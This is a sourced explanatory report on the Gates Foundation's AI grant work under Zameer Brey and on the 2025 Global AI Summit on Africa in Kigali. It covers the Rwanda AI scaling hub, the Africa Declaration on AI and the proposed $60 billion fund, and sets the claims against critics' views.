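# Zameer Brey, the Gates Foundation and the 2025 Global AI Summit on Africa

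## Zameer Brey and the Gates Foundation's AI work before the summit

The first Global AI Summit on Africa met in Kigali, Rwanda, on 3 and 4 April 2025. It produced the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence, and the Gates Foundation pledged money there for an AI hub in Rwanda. The foundation is best known for its work on vaccines and infectious disease, but by then it had been paying researchers in poorer countries to try out AI for almost two years. On the day the summit opened, Basinga and Gitau (2025) argued in *Why Africa has a real chance to lead the way in AI* that AI was worth a health funder's interest because health and development budgets were tightening and AI might deliver tools that work faster and cost less.

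Rwanda's Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution (C4IR Rwanda), a technology policy centre that the country set up with the World Economic Forum, co-hosted the summit and is to host the planned hub. Smart Africa, an alliance of African governments for digital policy, and Qhala, a Kenyan technology firm, helped prepare the Africa Declaration. The policy background to the summit was the African Union's Continental AI Strategy, which the union's ministers endorsed in July 2024. Its recommendations to member states are to write national AI policies, invest in data, computing and skills, and direct AI towards development goals such as health, farming and education. The strategy is a policy framework and does not legally bind governments.

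Zameer Brey coordinates the Gates Foundation's approach to AI. His published views come from interviews and a panel discussion, none of them in Kigali.

### Brey's job

Brey trained as a doctor at the University of Cape Town, where he also earned an MBA, a doctorate in health systems and a master's degree in law. He joined the Gates Foundation in 2015 and led its tuberculosis programme in South Africa. In the spring of 2023 he became the first head of "technology diffusion" in the global health division. "I just join dots," he said when asked to explain the job in an interview published on 9 June by Devex, a development news site (Beasley, 2023, *Gates Foundation's global health tech chief on the future of AI use*). He meant that he matched the problems of poor communities with tools the foundation was already funding, or might fund. He started from the problems because, in clinical and public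 health work, he had seen technology that did not suit its setting leave the poor further behind, whatever its makers intended.

By August 2023 Brey was interim deputy director, and his title has since changed to deputy director. *Zameer Brey*, an undated Gates Foundation staff profile, describes a role across the whole foundation, not only its health division, in which he coordinates its approach to the "equitable and safe" use of AI and oversees its AI grant calls, outside advisory board and guiding principles. The profile, which gives his title as deputy director, was still online in June 2026 and is the latest evidence that he holds the post.

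Some of the foundation's AI bodies were older than Brey's job. Suzman, the foundation's chief executive, writes in *The first principles guiding our work with AI* that the foundation set up an internal task force in March 2023 to work out what role AI should play in its programmes. He also promised a committee of outside experts on "ethics and equity". By August the foundation was calling it the AI Ethics and Safety Advisory committee, and Juliana Rotich, a co-founder of the Nairobi technology incubator iHub, had agreed to join.

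The six principles are to keep to the foundation's values, design tools together with the people who will use them, proceed responsibly, protect privacy and security, build for equitable access, and be transparent. Most are so general that few funders would object to them. The commitment with the most practical effect is under "proceed responsibly", where Suzman says the foundation will start with a confined set of uses and expand only as evidence accumulates. He argues for caution because language models learn patterns from large bodies of data, and marginalised communities had little part in shaping them, so the models are more likely to make errors about those communities and to repeat old biases. The foundation has since published a new set, *Principles guiding our work with AI* (2026).

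### The 2023 grants and the African call

The foundation's first large test of these ideas was a call for proposals in May 2023 under Grand Challenges, its programme of open research competitions. The call, *Catalyzing Equitable Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use*, focused on large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. It offered each project up to $100,000 for up to three months, from a budget of $3 million.

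Applicants could pursue any of three aims. They could show that a model helps people, such as officials dividing up a budget or nurses in a clinic, make decisions faster or more accurately. They could study the obstacles to using such models in poorer countries and how to address them. Or they could observe how vulnerable people use the models in practice. The call ruled out proposals with a weak method, no plan for checking the results or no thought for what would happen after the grant. It gave priority to projects that would spend at least 80% of the money in low- and middle-income countries.

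It also ruled out any proposal that did not use ChatGPT-4 or a model of similar ability. This partly conflicts with the same document's requirement that solutions be "locally driven and owned". In 2023 a team in Kampala or Recife could own the application, the local data and the relationship with patients, but the underlying model would usually belong to an American company.

Researchers submitted 1,334 applications in two weeks, more than 80% of them from low- and middle-income countries. GeekWire reported that the foundation raised the total funding to as much as $5 million. In August 2023 it chose 48 projects in 17 countries, fewer than 4% of the applications. According to ICTworks, a site about technology in international development, 36 of the projects concerned health, four education and three agriculture. Twenty-nine were in Africa, including one in Rwanda.

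Most of the projects put a chatbot or an assistant on top of an existing model and fed it local guidelines or local languages. The short descriptions that Grand Challenges published give a fair idea of the range:

- In Nigeria, the health company mDoc added ChatGPT-4 to Kem, a chatbot that coaches women on low incomes about their health.
- Sokoine University of Agriculture in Tanzania planned a Swahili chatbot to help farmers with limited literacy detect crop diseases.
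- A Brazilian institute set out to see whether AI could write an accurate summary when a patient leaves hospital, so that the next clinic has the facts it needs.
- In Nepal, researchers tested how accurately language models answer questions about sexual and maternal health in Nepali.

The Nepali project is the clearest test of the four, because its result could have been that the models were not good enough. The others were closer to product development with some measurement. Three months is long enough to find out whether a chatbot answers correctly and whether people will use it, but far too short to find out whether it reduces deaths in childbirth. The foundation planned to present findings at its annual meeting in Dakar that October, about two months after it announced the awards. Basinga and Gitau later wrote that early results showed Kem to be clinically accurate and suited to local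 culture, but they gave no figures, and both worked for organisations that fund this kind of work.

At that Dakar meeting, on 9 October 2023, the Science for Africa Foundation, a charity based in Nairobi, opened a follow-up funding call. Science for Africa Foundation's *Powering Africa’s digital health through artificial intelligence driven innovation* (2023) lists $2.4 million in funding from the Gates Foundation, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation and the charity's own Grand Challenges Africa programme. The Gates Foundation committed $1,053,906 to the charity for the call that month, according to its grant record, *Science for Africa Foundation (SFA)* (2023). Sister programmes in Ethiopia, Senegal, South Africa, Brazil and India ran their own calls alongside it.

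The new round dropped farming and finance and kept to health: support for clinical decisions, help for frontline workers, communication with patients, and public health policy. It also let applicants choose the AI tools that suited their setting. Grand Challenges (2024) announced more than 50 awards across the whole network on 31 July 2024. *Grand Challenges*, the South African Medical Research Council (SAMRC) account of the same awards, gives a total of more than $5 million and a term of 12 months, four times as long as in the first round. One Brazilian team proposed a model that rewrites medication instructions to suit the patient's level of literacy. By the time of the summit, the foundation and its partners had funded about a hundred small AI projects, and the practical question had become which of them to expand.

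### What Brey thinks AI can do in a clinic

Most of Brey's examples in June 2023 were about office work. Language models could write first drafts, take over repetitive paperwork, and shorten the time between a research finding and a policy based on it. They could also help a health ministry decide whether to spend 2% of its budget on tuberculosis supplies or on transport, based on which would do more good. The exception was the example of a farmer in Rwanda or Kenya who photographs a diseased crop and gets back a diagnosis and a plan.

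Brey's later interview in Exemplars News, *It's an understatement to say AI will be a game changer*, is more ambitious and focuses much more on clinical care. It is undated, but Brey mentions the almost 50 funded projects, so it comes after August 2023. Cardiologists say some heart sounds take thousands of examples to learn to recognise. Many poor countries have only a few cardiologists for a large population, so patients wait weeks or months for an appointment at a distant hospital. If a nurse could hold a phone to a patient's chest and have software interpret the sound, the nurse could do part of a job that would otherwise take years of training.

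In his second example, which is hypothetical, an inexperienced doctor in rural Sudan is treating a baby who is struggling to breathe. The doctor asks ChatGPT for help and photographs the room. ChatGPT identifies a CPAP machine, which keeps the airways open with a steady flow of air, and explains how to connect it, how to monitor the baby and whom to call if things get worse.

Brey said of the cardiology tool that "we're not there yet" and that he is "not talking about replacing the cardiologist". The tool would suggest a diagnosis with 90% accuracy, the general practitioner would pass it on with a proposal to refer the patient, and the specialist would decide. This would save the specialist time and may save the patient a journey. Although Brey does not say so, the specialist's review also supports his argument, because a tool that is wrong one time in ten is tolerable only if somebody competent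 checks its answer. In the Sudanese case nobody does, at least not in the first minutes, so the tool has to be compared with what the doctor would have managed alone.

Horizon1000, the foundation's later $50 million programme with OpenAI, is also set in clinics. Lichtenberg (2026) reported on it in January 2026 in *Gates Foundation, OpenAI unveil $50 million ‘Horizon 1000’ initiative*.

### Why build for poorer countries

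Brey worries that because capital flows to the rich world, developers will design for it, and the people with the most to gain will wait years for the benefits to reach them. As evidence, he cites his own tests of a model. He gave it a typical case of a patient with both tuberculosis and HIV, and it got the diagnosis and the treatment wrong. He said a first-year medical student who did as badly would not have passed. When he added one word, his location, the model got 85% of the diagnosis right.

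He concludes that AI needs more data from poorer countries, but the second half of the experiment supports this less well than the first. If adding one word corrected most of the answer, the model already contained much of the relevant information and had defaulted to a patient somewhere else. That default is dangerous in a clinic, where a busy nurse may not think to type the country's name, but a developer can fix some of the problem by building the location into the tool. In any case, the experiment was a single informal trial.

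As an example of bias, Brey cited a model that produced a white man in gloves when asked for a picture of a community health worker in Africa. He had never seen a white man do that job there. He thought such results needed attention while building but were not a reason to slow down.

The other obstacles Brey names are language and computing power. Where many people cannot read well, typing in a local language is no solution, and the tools have to work by voice. Brey spoke of 2,000 languages worldwide, which is too low; Basinga and Gitau count more than that in Africa alone. He was angrier about computing power, and compared the queue for chips to the queue for COVID vaccines, in which those who could pay most were served first. Researchers had pleaded with the foundation for access. Some could not rent computing power online because of problems such as credit cards and foreign exchange. He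 suggested a "GAVI for compute", named after the alliance that buys vaccines for poor countries. It would be a joint buyer that would lower the price and share the supply more evenly.

Brey also thinks the 1,334 applications disproved the myth that poorer countries are not ready for AI. They show that many researchers there had ideas and could write them up in two weeks, and he judged at least 100 of the proposals to be of really high quality. But the number of applications doesn't show whether a rural clinic with unreliable power is ready to use the results.

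### Evidence, and what "safe" means

In 2023 Brey said the grants were a response to partners who kept asking what they should and should not do with AI. He told Devex that there was "a lot of hype" and that the foundation wanted to lead with evidence.

He came closer to a standard at a World Health Organization roundtable on 20 February 2026, recorded in dig.watch's *Catalyzing Global Investment in AI for Health* (2026). He set out four levels of evaluation: whether the model works, whether the product works, whether it fits into clinicians' work, and whether it improves anyone's health. He said funders had concentrated on the first two. To show why the third matters, he described a tool whose "AI assist" button appeared at the end of a consultation, after the doctor had made notes, written the prescription and counselled the patient. Nobody wanted assistance by then, and the results changed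 when the developers moved the button earlier. On this scale, most of the foundation's three-month grants could reach only the lower levels.

The word "safe" recurs throughout this work, and Beasley asked Brey what it meant in the 2023 call. Brey said applicants had to show that they would not compromise anyone's personal information or build on existing prejudice, and that they had thought about ethics. Accuracy came up elsewhere in the interview as one item in a list. Clinical error was more prominent in the Exemplars interview, which covered the failed tuberculosis case, and by 2026 it was central to his argument. He told the roundtable that nobody would fly if one in a hundred flights from Delhi crashed, and that health care should accept no risk of error. He called for "verified AI", which would let clinicians trace how the model got from the patient's details to its recommendation and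 would have safeguards to stop it from prescribing a drug the patient is allergic to.

A standard of zero error, taken literally, would rule out both the 90% accurate heart tool and most doctors. The standard makes more sense for the safeguards than for the diagnosis. Software can check every prescription against recorded allergies and block the ones that match, but no one can promise that a heart sound will always be read correctly.

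Brey's concept of safety is limited to clinics and grant projects. Suzman's principles also cover the danger of misinformation. Neither the Devex interview nor the second part of the Exemplars interview discusses the wider risks that occupy much of the AI safety field, such as people losing control of very capable systems or using them to build weapons. When Brey discusses the AI industry as a whole, he complains that too little of what it makes reaches the people he is trying to help.

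## What was said and pledged in Kigali, 3 and 4 April 2025

The summit in Kigali was also mainly about who benefits from AI. C4IR Rwanda and the country's Ministry of ICT and Innovation hosted it at the Kigali Convention Centre, in collaboration with the World Economic Forum. The theme was "AI and Africa's Demographic Dividend". A demographic dividend is the economic gain a country can make while a large share of its people are of working age. Digital Watch's *Global AI Summit on Africa* describes the summit as invitation-only.

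Published attendance figures range from more than 1,000 to more than 2,000. C4IR Rwanda's *Global AI Summit on Africa 2025* (2025), the organisers' web page, lists more than 2,000 delegates of 97 nationalities, including over 400 students and young innovators. The New Times, a Rwandan newspaper, reported more than 1,000 participants from 95 countries in *Inaugural Global AI Summit on Africa opens in Kigali*, written as the summit was opening. Rwanda Convention Bureau's *Global AI Summit on Africa* had announced 1,000 participants in advance, so the lower figure looks like a planning estimate that reporters kept using. Chinasa Okolo, an AI governance researcher who spoke at the summit's youth session, puts attendance at almost 2,000 in *AI is not Africa's savior* (2025).

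Presidents Paul Kagame of Rwanda and Faure Gnassingbé of Togo were on the main panel on the first morning. *Key takeaways from the Global AI Summit on Africa* (Ochieng, 2025), an account for the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP), quotes Kagame as saying that Africa "must not be just a market for AI but an active player". The summit programme also listed remarks by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which later became the Gates Foundation's partner in Horizon1000.

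The organisers' description of the presidents' panel included a forecast that AI could add $2.9 trillion to Africa's economy by 2030, lift 11 million people out of poverty and create 500,000 jobs a year. The sum is roughly the continent's current annual output, and the programme gives no method for it. CIPESA, an African civil-society group that works on technology policy, reports in *Why It’s Not Yet Uhuru for Artificial Intelligence in Africa* (2025) that speakers at an independent webinar on the eve of the summit criticised the forecast. They said African governments had not made AI policy inclusively or invested in a workforce with the necessary skills.

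### The foundation's speakers

Bill Gates, the foundation's chair, spoke by video link in the opening session. His main example was pregnancy, where AI could pick out high-risk cases in rural areas so that health workers know which women need to be at a centre with better care. According to allAfrica, he said this "could save millions of other lives across Africa". Neither allAfrica nor iAfrica, which also covered the speech, reports an estimate behind the "millions" or the period they cover. For a warning to save a life, the woman must also be able to reach a centre in time, and the centre must have the staff and supplies to treat her.

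The foundation could point to related work. In their article that day, Basinga and Gitau described a Kenyan study in which Grace Githemo of Kenyatta University and colleagues trained 500 nurses and midwives to find high-risk conditions with portable ultrasound. But they wrote that AI features for the devices were still "on the horizon", so the study had so far tested only ultrasound and training.

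Gates also said that AI was helping farmers understand changing weather patterns and helping students in the classroom, and that it could guide citizens through government paperwork. He acknowledged that some countries were reducing their commitments to global health and development, and he hinted at new partnerships over the summer. His statement that Africa could lead in AI and not only benefit from it matches the ending of Basinga and Gitau's article almost word for word. The press quotations are rough. Both reports quote Gates describing tools that "save their food lives", which is probably a transcription error.

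Trevor Mundel, the foundation's president of global health, was on Thursday afternoon's health panel with speakers from the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, and the health technology organisation Audere. Bilal Mateen, chief AI officer of the global health organisation PATH, moderated. Stewart Collis, who works on digital tools for farmers at the foundation, was on the agriculture panel. No published account of what Mundel or Collis said has been found. The health panel seems to have been recorded, because another panellist, Mitchell Baker, who for many years led Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, gives timestamps for her remarks in favour of open technology.

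Paulin Basinga, the foundation's Africa director, said in a statement for the launch of the Africa Declaration that Africa's digital transformation "must be shaped by African priorities, talent, and leadership". He called the planned Africa AI Council "a bold and necessary platform" and linked it to the foundation's new scaling hubs, which he said would help countries adopt "mature AI technologies". The statement comes from promotional material. TechArena's *Global AI Summit Launches Africa’s AI Declaration and $60B Innovation Fund* (2025) appeared in a section where companies share their own stories, and Etyang (2025), in *Milestone as Qhala launches Africa AI Declaration at Global Summit*, repeated most of the text for a Kenyan newspaper. Both articles mention the Gates Foundation's support for the launch, but neither explains what the support was or what it cost.

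### What is known of Brey's part

No published remarks by Zameer Brey at the summit have been found. His name is also missing from the surviving part of the programme, but this proves little. That part comes from a copy of the organisers' web page that Yorktown Solutions, a firm acting for the Rwanda Development Board, filed with the US Department of Justice under the rules for foreign agents. The page had separate tabs for Thursday, Friday and the side events, and the copy shows only Thursday's sessions. Even Thursday's list is incomplete, since it omits Baker from the health panellists.

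Two accounts by people who attended describe some of the missing sessions, but neither names Brey. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Responsible AI in Africa* (2025) covers the closing panel on governance and a panel on trust and safety, where speakers discussed the idea of an African AI safety institute. Ochieng mentions an interactive session on AI safety, at which UNDP's Jennifer Louie called for preventive measures that suit local conditions.

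Brey is more likely to have been at an event the day before the summit, because it concerned the AI grants he oversees. The foundation held the Grand Challenges AI Community Convening, a workshop for more than 100 innovators, in Kigali on 2 April, according to *CMED Health Among Global Innovators at Gates Foundation Grand Challenges AI Convening*, a notice from IRIIC, a research centre at United International University in Bangladesh.

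The Aurum Institute's *Aurum Showcases Innovation at Global Summit on AI* (2025), a grantee's account of both the convening and the summit, describes some of the discussions. Aurum's staff co-led a session on how to adapt a tool to one place without making it useless elsewhere, and another on accuracy, bias and whose values guide an AI system. Its Ghana office demonstrated software that helps clinicians make decisions, in a gallery of 30 organisations selected by the foundation. Aurum does not mention Brey either. He may well have been in Kigali, but his job description does not show that he attended, and his interviews elsewhere do not show what he said at the summit.

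### The memorandum for the Rwandan hub

The foundation's most specific promise was money for the Rwanda AI Scaling Hub, a national centre that would pick AI tools already shown to work and help spread them. Mundel and Paula Ingabire, Rwanda's minister of ICT and innovation, signed a memorandum of understanding, a statement of intent that is usually not enforceable as a contract. *Rwanda signs $7.5m deal with Gates Foundation to launch AI hub* (Sugira, 2025) dates the signing to Friday 4 April, as do the ministry's photo captions in PC Tech Magazine's *Rwanda, Gates Foundation Sign MoU to Establish an AI Scaling Hub*. A caption in The New Times' *Key projects as Rwanda’s AI hub funding rises to Rwf25bn* (2025), an October article about a later funding increase, gives 3 April, which is probably a mistake.

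The press release that Sugira reproduces sets out the terms:

- The foundation pledges up to $7.5 million over three years.
- C4IR Rwanda hosts the hub.
- The hub starts with health care, agriculture and education.
- Its task is to "identify, develop, and scale" AI tools, and to ensure that people use them ethically, inclusively and sustainably.

Langat (2025), in *Gates Foundation to fund AI scaling hubs in Africa*, adds that other countries in the region will be able to take part. Langat, like several other reporters, left out the words "up to" and wrote of a $7.5 million partnership. The foundation pledged at most $7.5 million, so it could spend much less without breaking its pledge. If it spent the full amount, one country would receive more than the foundation's entire first round of AI grants in 2023.

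Mundel said in the release that the partners would "break down barriers to scale", but did not name the barriers. African Business' *Africa forges own AI path at Kigali summit* paraphrases him as mentioning barriers to adoption and the need to reach the communities that most need the technology. CIPESA describes the obstacles raised at the summit more specifically. Africa has less than 1% of the world's data centre capacity, and only 5% of its AI specialists have the computing power they need for complex work. A hub that spends at most $2.5 million a year on average cannot do much about either shortage. It could more plausibly help with cheaper problems, such as testing a tool in more clinics or getting a ministry to approve it.

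Ingabire said the partnership builds on ideas that had already proved effective in tests. There was little evidence for this in April 2025, because most of the foundation's AI grants had been too short to measure effects on health. The hub may have few tools to choose from if it requires strong evidence of better health, harvests or schooling. If it accepts weaker evidence, it will have to do much of the testing itself and pay for it from the same budget.

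The release says only that there were "conversations ongoing" about similar hubs in Senegal, Kenya and Nigeria, but CIPESA reported that the foundation planned to set up all three within 12 months.

### Criticism of the summit, and the replies

Okolo argues that the summit treated AI as a cure for problems as different as corruption, weak infrastructure and armed conflict. One piece of evidence is a report calling AI "the Only Way to Transform Critical Sectors in Sub-Saharan Africa", which delegates received at a session sponsored by Google, Sand Technologies and the African Leadership University. Okolo points out that technology companies have an interest in such claims, because African governments are probably the largest market for AI on the continent. She also objects to a proposal she heard at the summit to build a large language model for every African language. Many of these languages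 lack the necessary data, and she thinks smaller models that run on phones would be more useful.

One handout and a few remarks do not establish what the summit's participants as a whole believed, and Okolo also calls the event a significant milestone. The $2.9 trillion forecast is better evidence for her charge, because the organisers put it in their own programme. Gates's reference to "millions" of lives also fits the charge. The Rwandan hub does not fit it well, because it has a modest budget, covers three sectors and has a stated preference for tools that already work.

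Menzi Ndhlovu, an analyst at the consultancy Signal Risk in Cape Town, went further than Okolo, telling African Business that countries should fix basic infrastructure before they talk about AI. Okolo's position is easier to defend. She notes that AI requires investment in electricity, internet access and schools, which would benefit people even if enthusiasm for AI collapsed. She worries that governments will neglect development work unrelated to AI, a concern that applies however capable the models become.

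Baker reports a separate concern that Western funding was influencing the summit's direction. She heard this from people she does not name, and she leaves it to those who know the region better to judge the event as a whole. The Gates Foundation's known role gives the concern some substance. The foundation had a speaker in the opening session and on at least two panels, supported the launch of the Declaration, held its own event the day before and promised to pay for the hub.

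Okolo, however, noticed how few European and North American development agencies had come, which she attributes to Rwanda's conflict with the Democratic Republic of Congo. Both observations can be true. A private foundation that attends probably has more influence when government donors stay away or cut their budgets. A Rwandan institution is to run the hub, which is evidence against the foundation controlling it, but it is not clear from the press release who will choose the tools.

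Mateen defended the summit in African Business. "No individual event is going to solve all the problems," he said, but he argued that such meetings keep up momentum and that it was important to see African leaders take over a discussion the G7 countries had dominated. The World Economic Forum's *Future-proofing AI in health* (2025), an article for the summit, expresses a similar hope that the world will see African entrepreneurs as contributors to AI in health rather than passive recipients. Mateen is not neutral, since he moderated Mundel's panel and PATH has long received grants from the Gates Foundation. His defence also does not answer Okolo's charge, because a summit can be an important symbol and still oversell AI.

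Darlington Akogo, who runs minoHealth AI Labs in Accra and was also on the programme, gave a more mixed report. He thought the summit had succeeded in attracting money from development funds. The venture capitalists he met were looking for companies to back, but he believed the high cost of running AI projects in Africa sometimes put them off.

The most direct reply to the critics, who had asked where the builders, investors and outcomes were, is CIO Africa's *Why GAISAfrica2025 Was Africa’s AI Inflection Point* (2025), by the technology executive Timothy Laku. For builders, Laku reasonably points to the 400 students and young innovators, who he says gave talks, demonstrations and workshops. For investors, he offers the proposed $60 billion Africa AI Fund, which is a poor answer because a proposed fund has no investors until somebody pays in. His outcomes are mainly the Declaration, the council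 and national plans, all of which had yet to produce results. He also expects the scaling hubs to provide computing power and data infrastructure, but neither is promised in the press release on the Rwandan hub.

Baker praised the side events. One gathered AI practitioners from around the continent who rarely meet in person. It reminded her of when the Firefox community first met in person, after years of working remotely, and of how much more productive they were afterwards. She also spoke on an evening panel at a research colloquium, where the conversation in the room nearly drowned out the microphones. Qhala's colloquium, which may be the same one, brought together more than 100 AI researchers from Africa and the diaspora, according to TechArena.

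## The Africa Declaration and the proposed $60 billion fund

Crystal Rugege, the managing director of C4IR Rwanda, presented the Africa Declaration at the end of the summit on 4 April 2025. It is five pages long, including the French version, according to the law firm Deneys. The *Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* (AI Expo Africa, 2025) sets out three aims: to use AI to make African economies more innovative and competitive, to make the continent a world leader in "ethical, trustworthy, and inclusive" adoption of AI, and to encourage responsible and sustainable ways of designing, using and governing the technology.

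### The commitments

The first of the seven groups of commitments covers talent. The signatories promise AI teaching for young people at every level, university courses that give students globally competitive skills, stronger PhD programmes, and public education about the benefits and risks of AI. They also endorse an African AI Scientific Panel, with experts from Africa and the diaspora, to promote research on those risks and on AI's social and economic effects.

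The signatories promise a framework for open African data sets and open AI models in fields such as health care, farming, education and climate. They also promise to protect privacy and intellectual property, and to ensure that everyone shares fairly in the benefits. These promises partly conflict, because a data set open to a student in Accra is normally also open to a company in California. The signatories do not say what licence or payment would keep the company from taking most of the value.

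The computing commitments are probably the most expensive. The signatories say they will set up regional data centres with high-performance computers, connect them with a fast continental network, and give universities, research centres and start-ups affordable access. They call this "sovereign" infrastructure but do not define the word. It could mean only that the computers are in Africa, or that Africans own them and no foreign supplier can cut them off, which is much harder to achieve.

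On markets, they promise regional hubs to help African-led ventures grow, an "Africa-first" approach to buying AI, and use of the continent's free trade area to help firms sell across borders. They also want regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under a regulator's supervision before the full rules apply. The hubs sound like the one the Gates Foundation promised to fund in Rwanda, but the declaration mentions neither the foundation nor that hub.

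The Africa Declaration lists the proposed $60 billion fund under investment. Under governance, the signatories support national AI policies in line with the African Union's strategy, a platform for sharing what governments learn about regulation, and rules that let data cross borders. They endorse the Africa AI Council under institutional cooperation.

The Africa Declaration contains little on safety. One guiding principle calls for safeguards to prevent harm and to protect privacy, transparency and human rights, and the preamble refers to earlier AI summits at Bletchley, Seoul and Paris. But the signatories do not promise to test AI systems before people use them, to report accidents or to set up a safety institute. The data commitments are more specific and refer to encryption standards, national data protection laws and the African Union's data policy.

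The Declaration does not appear to bind any government legally. It uses treaty language such as "we shall", and the people who signed it describe themselves as "duly authorized", but it lacks the terms a treaty would normally have on how states ratify it and when it takes effect. It also has no deadlines, reporting duty or penalties, so a government that did nothing would break only a political promise.

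Six months after the summit, Onunwa and Shehu (2025) scored 20 African countries on a twelve-point scale in *State of AI Policy in Africa 2025*. More than half had published or drafted a national AI strategy, but only a fraction had attached a budget, laws or a way to monitor progress.

### Who signed it

The list at the end of the Declaration has 54 signatories, made up of 52 countries, the African Union and Smart Africa. Press reports differ because Etyang gives the total, while Deneys counts only the countries. Three of the African Union's 55 member states are not on the list: the Democratic Republic of Congo, Tanzania and the Sahrawi Republic. Congo's conflict with Rwanda may well explain its absence.

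It is less clear who signed for each country. Semafor's *Africa’s AI ambitions take the spotlight in Rwanda* reported that cabinet officials from about 20 African countries were expected, and Etyang counts just over 20 African leaders at the launch. The Declaration refers to "ministers and officials" and lists the countries without naming who signed for them. So the signatories for about 30 countries may have been officials with no control over a budget.

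The Gates Foundation has not signed the Declaration. ITWeb's *Africa plans to establish a $60 billion AI fund* names it as a supporter, but the only detailed record of that support is the launch statement by Paulin Basinga, the foundation's Africa director, which was not a pledge to the $60 billion fund.

### The wording of the fund clause

The clause begins "A $60 billion Africa AI Fund will be established" and calls for public, private and philanthropic money. The fund would pay for AI infrastructure, the growth of African AI companies, training and research, while upholding "principles of equity and inclusion". The clause does not name a manager, contributors or a date. It also includes no basis for the $60 billion figure, no period for raising the money, and no split between grants and investments that have to earn a return.

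The fund clause is also worded more weakly than the others. The signatories write "we shall" on talent, data, computing and markets, but the fund clause does not commit anyone in particular to setting up the fund.

Many press accounts went further than the Declaration's text. African Business reported a resolution "establishing" the fund, and an analysis on allAfrica called the resolution a landmark. News Ghana's *Africa’s US$60 Billion AI Dream Confronts Governance Reality* (2026) says that leaders "pledged to mobilize" the money. ITWeb was more cautious, writing "set to be established", and CIPESA called the fund "prospective". The New Times reported that Rugege, who had just presented the Declaration, spoke of ambitions to raise the money. The text supports calling the fund "proposed" or "planned" but not "established", and it contains no pledge of a specific sum by anyone.

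The target is also very large relative to the market. News Ghana puts AI-related funding for African start-ups at more than $200 million over two years, so the fund would be up to 300 times that amount. Governments would struggle to provide much of it. Public debt averaged 66% of GDP across the continent in 2024, and more than 20 countries were in debt distress or at high risk of it.

Donald Kaberuka, a former president of the African Development Bank, told the summit that the world has no shortage of capital for AI. Gomera (2025), in *The Promise and Challenge of AI for Africa*, agrees and thinks the difficulty is channelling it, for example from the pension savings of ageing rich countries to African companies. This is a reasonable argument for some kind of fund. But the Declaration doesn't specify who runs the fund, what return to expect or who bears the losses, all of which a pension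 manager would want to know.

### Whether electricity should come first

Menzi Ndhlovu, the Signal Risk analyst, wanted countries to fix basic infrastructure such as electricity and telephone networks before talking about AI. According to News Ghana, about 600 million Africans lack reliable electricity, and the continent falls $68 billion to $100 billion short of its infrastructure needs every year. Even if governments raised the full $60 billion for the AI fund and spent it on power lines and roads, it would not cover one year's shortfall. Africa's infrastructure needs are therefore much greater than the proposed spending on AI, but giving up on AI would not meet them.

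Gomera, writing for UNDP, bases the argument on what else the same resources could do. Gomera says that a mid-sized data centre uses as much electricity as 50,000 homes, and that the money that trains a group of AI engineers could train health workers. Gomera concludes that countries should keep AI for serious problems, such as food supply, disease outbreaks and the high cost of moving goods, not that Africa should wait.

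Usable records and the staff to maintain them are also scarce, though this shortage is less visible. In *Beyond Kigali*, Ibrahim (2025) draws on the experience of Development Gateway, an organisation that helps governments with data systems. Many African ministries still work on paper or depend on donor-funded servers. In Ethiopia's agriculture ministry, fewer than ten full-time staff were running 33 digital systems. Ibrahim argues that AI cannot spread without better data, infrastructure and staffing, and asks who will pay for them. Development Gateway has an interest in the answer because it does this kind of work, but the Ethiopian figure is hard to dispute. The quality of a chatbot that draws on those 33 systems will depend on how well so few people can keep the records up to date.

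Ibrahim's own example also counts against always putting the basics before AI. Development Gateway is working with the same ministry on an AI coding assistant to help its technical staff maintain their existing systems. A ministry that waited to use AI until it had enough staff would go without that help when it needed it most.

People who build AI replied that computing power was the main obstacle and that companies had begun to address it. Darlington Akogo of minoHealth AI Labs told African Business that "the computing issue was identified as the biggest challenge for Africa". Shortly before the summit, Cassava Technologies, founded by the Zimbabwean telecoms entrepreneur Strive Masiyiwa, had announced an "AI factory" with the American chip maker NVIDIA. Cassava planned to install NVIDIA's computing equipment and software in its South African data centres by June 2025 and then in Egypt,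 Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria. Akogo took this as a sign that solutions were arriving, and Bilal Mateen of PATH called it "real, tangible progress".

This addresses a different complaint from Ndhlovu's. Computing power may well be the main obstacle for a company like Akogo's, but not for a clinic without reliable electricity, and Cassava's data centres will also need a lot of electricity. The project also starts in countries where AI is already strongest. Lerato Mataboge, the African Union's commissioner for infrastructure and energy, has said that over 83% of AI start-up funding in early 2025 went to Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and Egypt, and all four are on Cassava's list. Gomera adds that a Rwandan company with its data on a server in Kenya or South Africa still depends on another country's laws.

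Cassava's project is a private investment that predates the Declaration, so it is not an early result of the fund either. CIPESA repeated the description of it as Africa's first AI-enabled data centre, but iAfrica has since reported on a planned site in Uganda that its backers call Africa's first AI factory.

### The money since Kigali

A month after the summit, an official from Senegal's digital ministry told reporters to expect nothing concrete before the next African Union summit, because the fund's governance was unclear. A Moroccan representative was more hopeful and thought it a good sign that the fund had at least been costed, though the Declaration contains no costing.

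In January 2026, News Ghana described the fund as "largely on paper", with no funding formula and no public timetable. The article is not very reliable. It wrongly lists the Democratic Republic of Congo as a signatory, and it calls the Africa AI Council's membership unclear two months after Smart Africa had published the members' names. It also says the Council is responsible for overseeing the fund, but the Declaration does not give it that role. Still, the article's main point is consistent with the other evidence. As of early December 2026, there was no public sign that the fund had a manager, that it legally existed, or that anyone had paid into it.

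Development banks and regional bodies have started separate plans. The African Development Bank and UNDP announced the AI 10 Billion Initiative at a forum in Nairobi on 9 and 10 February 2026. They and their private partners want to raise up to $10 billion by 2035 and create up to 40 million jobs, according to Developing Telecoms' *African AI initiative seeks to mobilise up to US$10 billion by 2035* (2026). That is $250 a job, which is plausible only if the money leads to a great deal of other investment. The East African Community has also adopted a declaration in Kigali to set up a Regional AI Technologies Fund, iAfrica reports.

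Neither is part of the $60 billion, since the first has its own sponsors, target and deadline, and the second belongs to a regional bloc. Both are also still targets or plans, so adding them together would not show how much money is available.

### The Africa AI Council

The Council has progressed further than the fund, though it started late. In February, TechAfrica News (2025) reported that Smart Africa would unveil all 15 members at the Kigali summit. Instead, Smart Africa's steering committee endorsed the idea of a council at a meeting in Kigali (CIO Africa, *Smart Africa Endorses Africa AI Council*), and the Declaration's signatories also endorsed it. Etyang reported that an operational roadmap would follow at the Transform Africa Summit, Smart Africa's own conference, also in Kigali. Nominations stayed open until 12 September.

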